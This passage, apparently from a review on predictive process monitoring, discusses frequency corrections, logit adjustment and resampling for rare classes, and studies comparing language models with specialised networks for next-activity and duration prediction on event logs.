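The frequency correction can replace the Petri net that models only the exceptional path. That net helps once more than half of the workshop's jobs need the unplanned repair, and the correction switches from Service to Unexpected at the same point. The correction needs only the new share, which a count of 100 recent jobs estimates with a standard error of five percentage points when the share is near one half. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) forecasts how a process model will change, and such forecasts might supply new shares before they appear in the counts.

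The correction assumes that the cases within each branch look the same as before. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this is doubtful for rare classes, whose few training examples may not be representative. The assumption can also fail for common classes. For example, if the additional repairs all come from one faulty batch of washing machines, the correction also raises the probability of a repair for every other machine. A rule that names the batch would be much better.

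### Favouring rare classes on purpose

The same calculation can favour rare classes even when no frequencies have changed. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives this version, called logit adjustment, from Bayes' rule. The method treats all classes as equally common by subtracting the logarithm of each class's training share from the network's raw score, or logit, for that class. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) describes a variant called LADE that adjusts to the class shares in the test data, which may be unequal.

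When the common branch has a 90% share and the rare branch 10%, logit adjustment chooses the rare branch whenever the network gives it a probability above 0.1. If the network gives it 0.15 and that probability is accurate, the choice will be wrong 85% of the time. This makes sense only if missing a rare case is at least nine times as bad as a false alarm.

Resampling is another way to favour rare classes. It shows the network their examples more often during training. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compares the two methods on photographs from 100 classes, with up to 100 times as many training images in some classes as in others. All three versions also use the paper's own method for varying the training images.

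| Method | Common classes | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Logit adjustment | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% | 47.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% | 45.0% |

Using both resampling and logit adjustment corrects the same imbalance twice, and common classes lose almost 14 points compared with logit adjustment alone. The last column gives rare classes far more weight than they would have in most processes. If we count only rare and common classes, replacing resampling with logit adjustment raises average accuracy only when more than about 19% of cases are rare, and adding resampling to logit adjustment raises it only when more than 72% are.

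A network may also have learned class shares that differ from those in the raw data, especially if its training already favoured rare classes. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) therefore estimates the shares from the network's own predictions. This raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points in 12 comparisons on two image collections.

These methods also work for sequences. *Taming the Long Tail in Human Mobility Prediction* (2024) builds a frequency adjustment into a network that predicts the next place a person will visit. No comparison with logit adjustment or resampling was reported for the process experiments that used rules. The closest equivalent was the Logic Tensor Network trained only on labels, which already produced part of the gains De Santis and colleagues reported.

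### Language models as prior knowledge

Large language models are trained on text about loans, invoices and hospitals, so they may contain information about a process that is missing from its log. *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining* (2025) studies how these models can use the meaning of activity names. For example, the names alone can be enough to infer that checking a request is unlikely to follow approving it.

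Some experiments remove this advantage by replacing the names with arbitrary symbols before fine-tuning the model. Fertig, Kirchdorfer and Sesterhenn did this with two small language models, Llama and Gemma, in *Revisiting Predictive Process Monitoring in the Age of Foundation Models* (2026). On each of the five logs, either an LSTM or a transformer trained from scratch predicted the next activity best, although the difference was tiny on one log. On BPIC 2012, the LSTM reached 78%, Gemma 64% and Llama 48%. About a quarter of the language models' errors there came from predicting the end of the case too early, a mistake the LSTM and the transformer did not make.

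Weytjens and Weber also replaced the names and found no consistent difference between pretrained GPT-2 models and networks of similar size trained from scratch. The language models in both studies had at most about four billion parameters. The results suggest that general training on text helps little once the names are replaced, but they do not show what a large model can do with the original names.

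Padella, de Leoni and Dumas (2026), in *Exploring LLM Features in Predictive Process Monitoring for Small-Scale Event-Logs*, kept the names. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 completed cases, a short description of the process and a running case, and asked it to predict the running case's total duration. They compared it with PGTNet, a specialised neural network, trained on either 100 cases or the full training set of 6,792 to 30,394 cases. The table shows the average error in minutes.

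| Log | Gemini, 100 cases | PGTNet, 100 cases | PGTNet, full training set | Gemini, names replaced by codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPIC 2012 | 6,508 | 8,856 | 3,888 | 9,246 |
| Bank account closures | 2,265 | 4,753 | 1,245 | 3,880 |
| Hospital emergency department | 115 | 132 | 97 | 2,077 |

With 100 cases, Gemini had a lower average error than PGTNet on all three logs, though the difference on the hospital log was smaller than the variation between samples. With the full training set, PGTNet was better on all three. A language model is therefore most useful for a new process with few records.

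Replacing the names with random codes made Gemini's predictions worse on every log, which Padella and colleagues take as evidence that it uses prior knowledge. The hospital result is too extreme for that to be the whole explanation, because simple methods that took the median duration of similar cases, without using the meaning of any name, had errors of only about 175 to 185 minutes. The codes probably interfered with Gemini's predictions as well as removing information.

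A second task was to predict whether a particular activity would occur. On the bank log, Gemini reached an F1 of 0.98, compared with 0.78 for the decision-tree method CatBoost on the same number of cases. Gemini still reached 0.96 with coded names, so the meaning of the names accounted for little of its advantage there.

Neither task shows whether a language model helps with rare cases in a large log, because Padella and colleagues did not report results by variant. Their prompt for BPIC 2012 also gives little information about the process beyond the fact that it handles loan applications at a Dutch financial institution. A stricter test of written knowledge would describe a new procedure in the prompt while all the example cases still followed the old one.

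### Changing the examples instead of the network

*Foundation Models for Event Prediction Across Heterogeneous Event Logs* presents a pretrained predictor that ignores activity names. Given up to 2,048 past traces from a new process, it predicts the next event without further training. Its average accuracy was 82% on easy logs, 64% on moderate ones and 35% on hard ones, compared with 83%, 66% and 38% for the best networks trained separately for each log.

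Operators could adapt such a model to drift by giving it newer traces, but keeping only the latest ones can fail when an old pattern returns. *Recall or Relearn?* (2026) shows this on three standard data streams, using a pretrained model that also learns from examples at prediction time. Just after an old pattern returned, accuracy was 17% to 51% with only the most recent examples, and at least 99% with stored examples of that pattern. Discarding all earlier examples as soon as a detector flagged the change also restored accuracy, because two batches of new data were enough to relearn these patterns.

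A business process may produce new examples much more slowly, which would make stored traces more valuable. A dated record of which procedure was in force would help operators choose the right traces, even if nobody had translated the procedures into formal rules.
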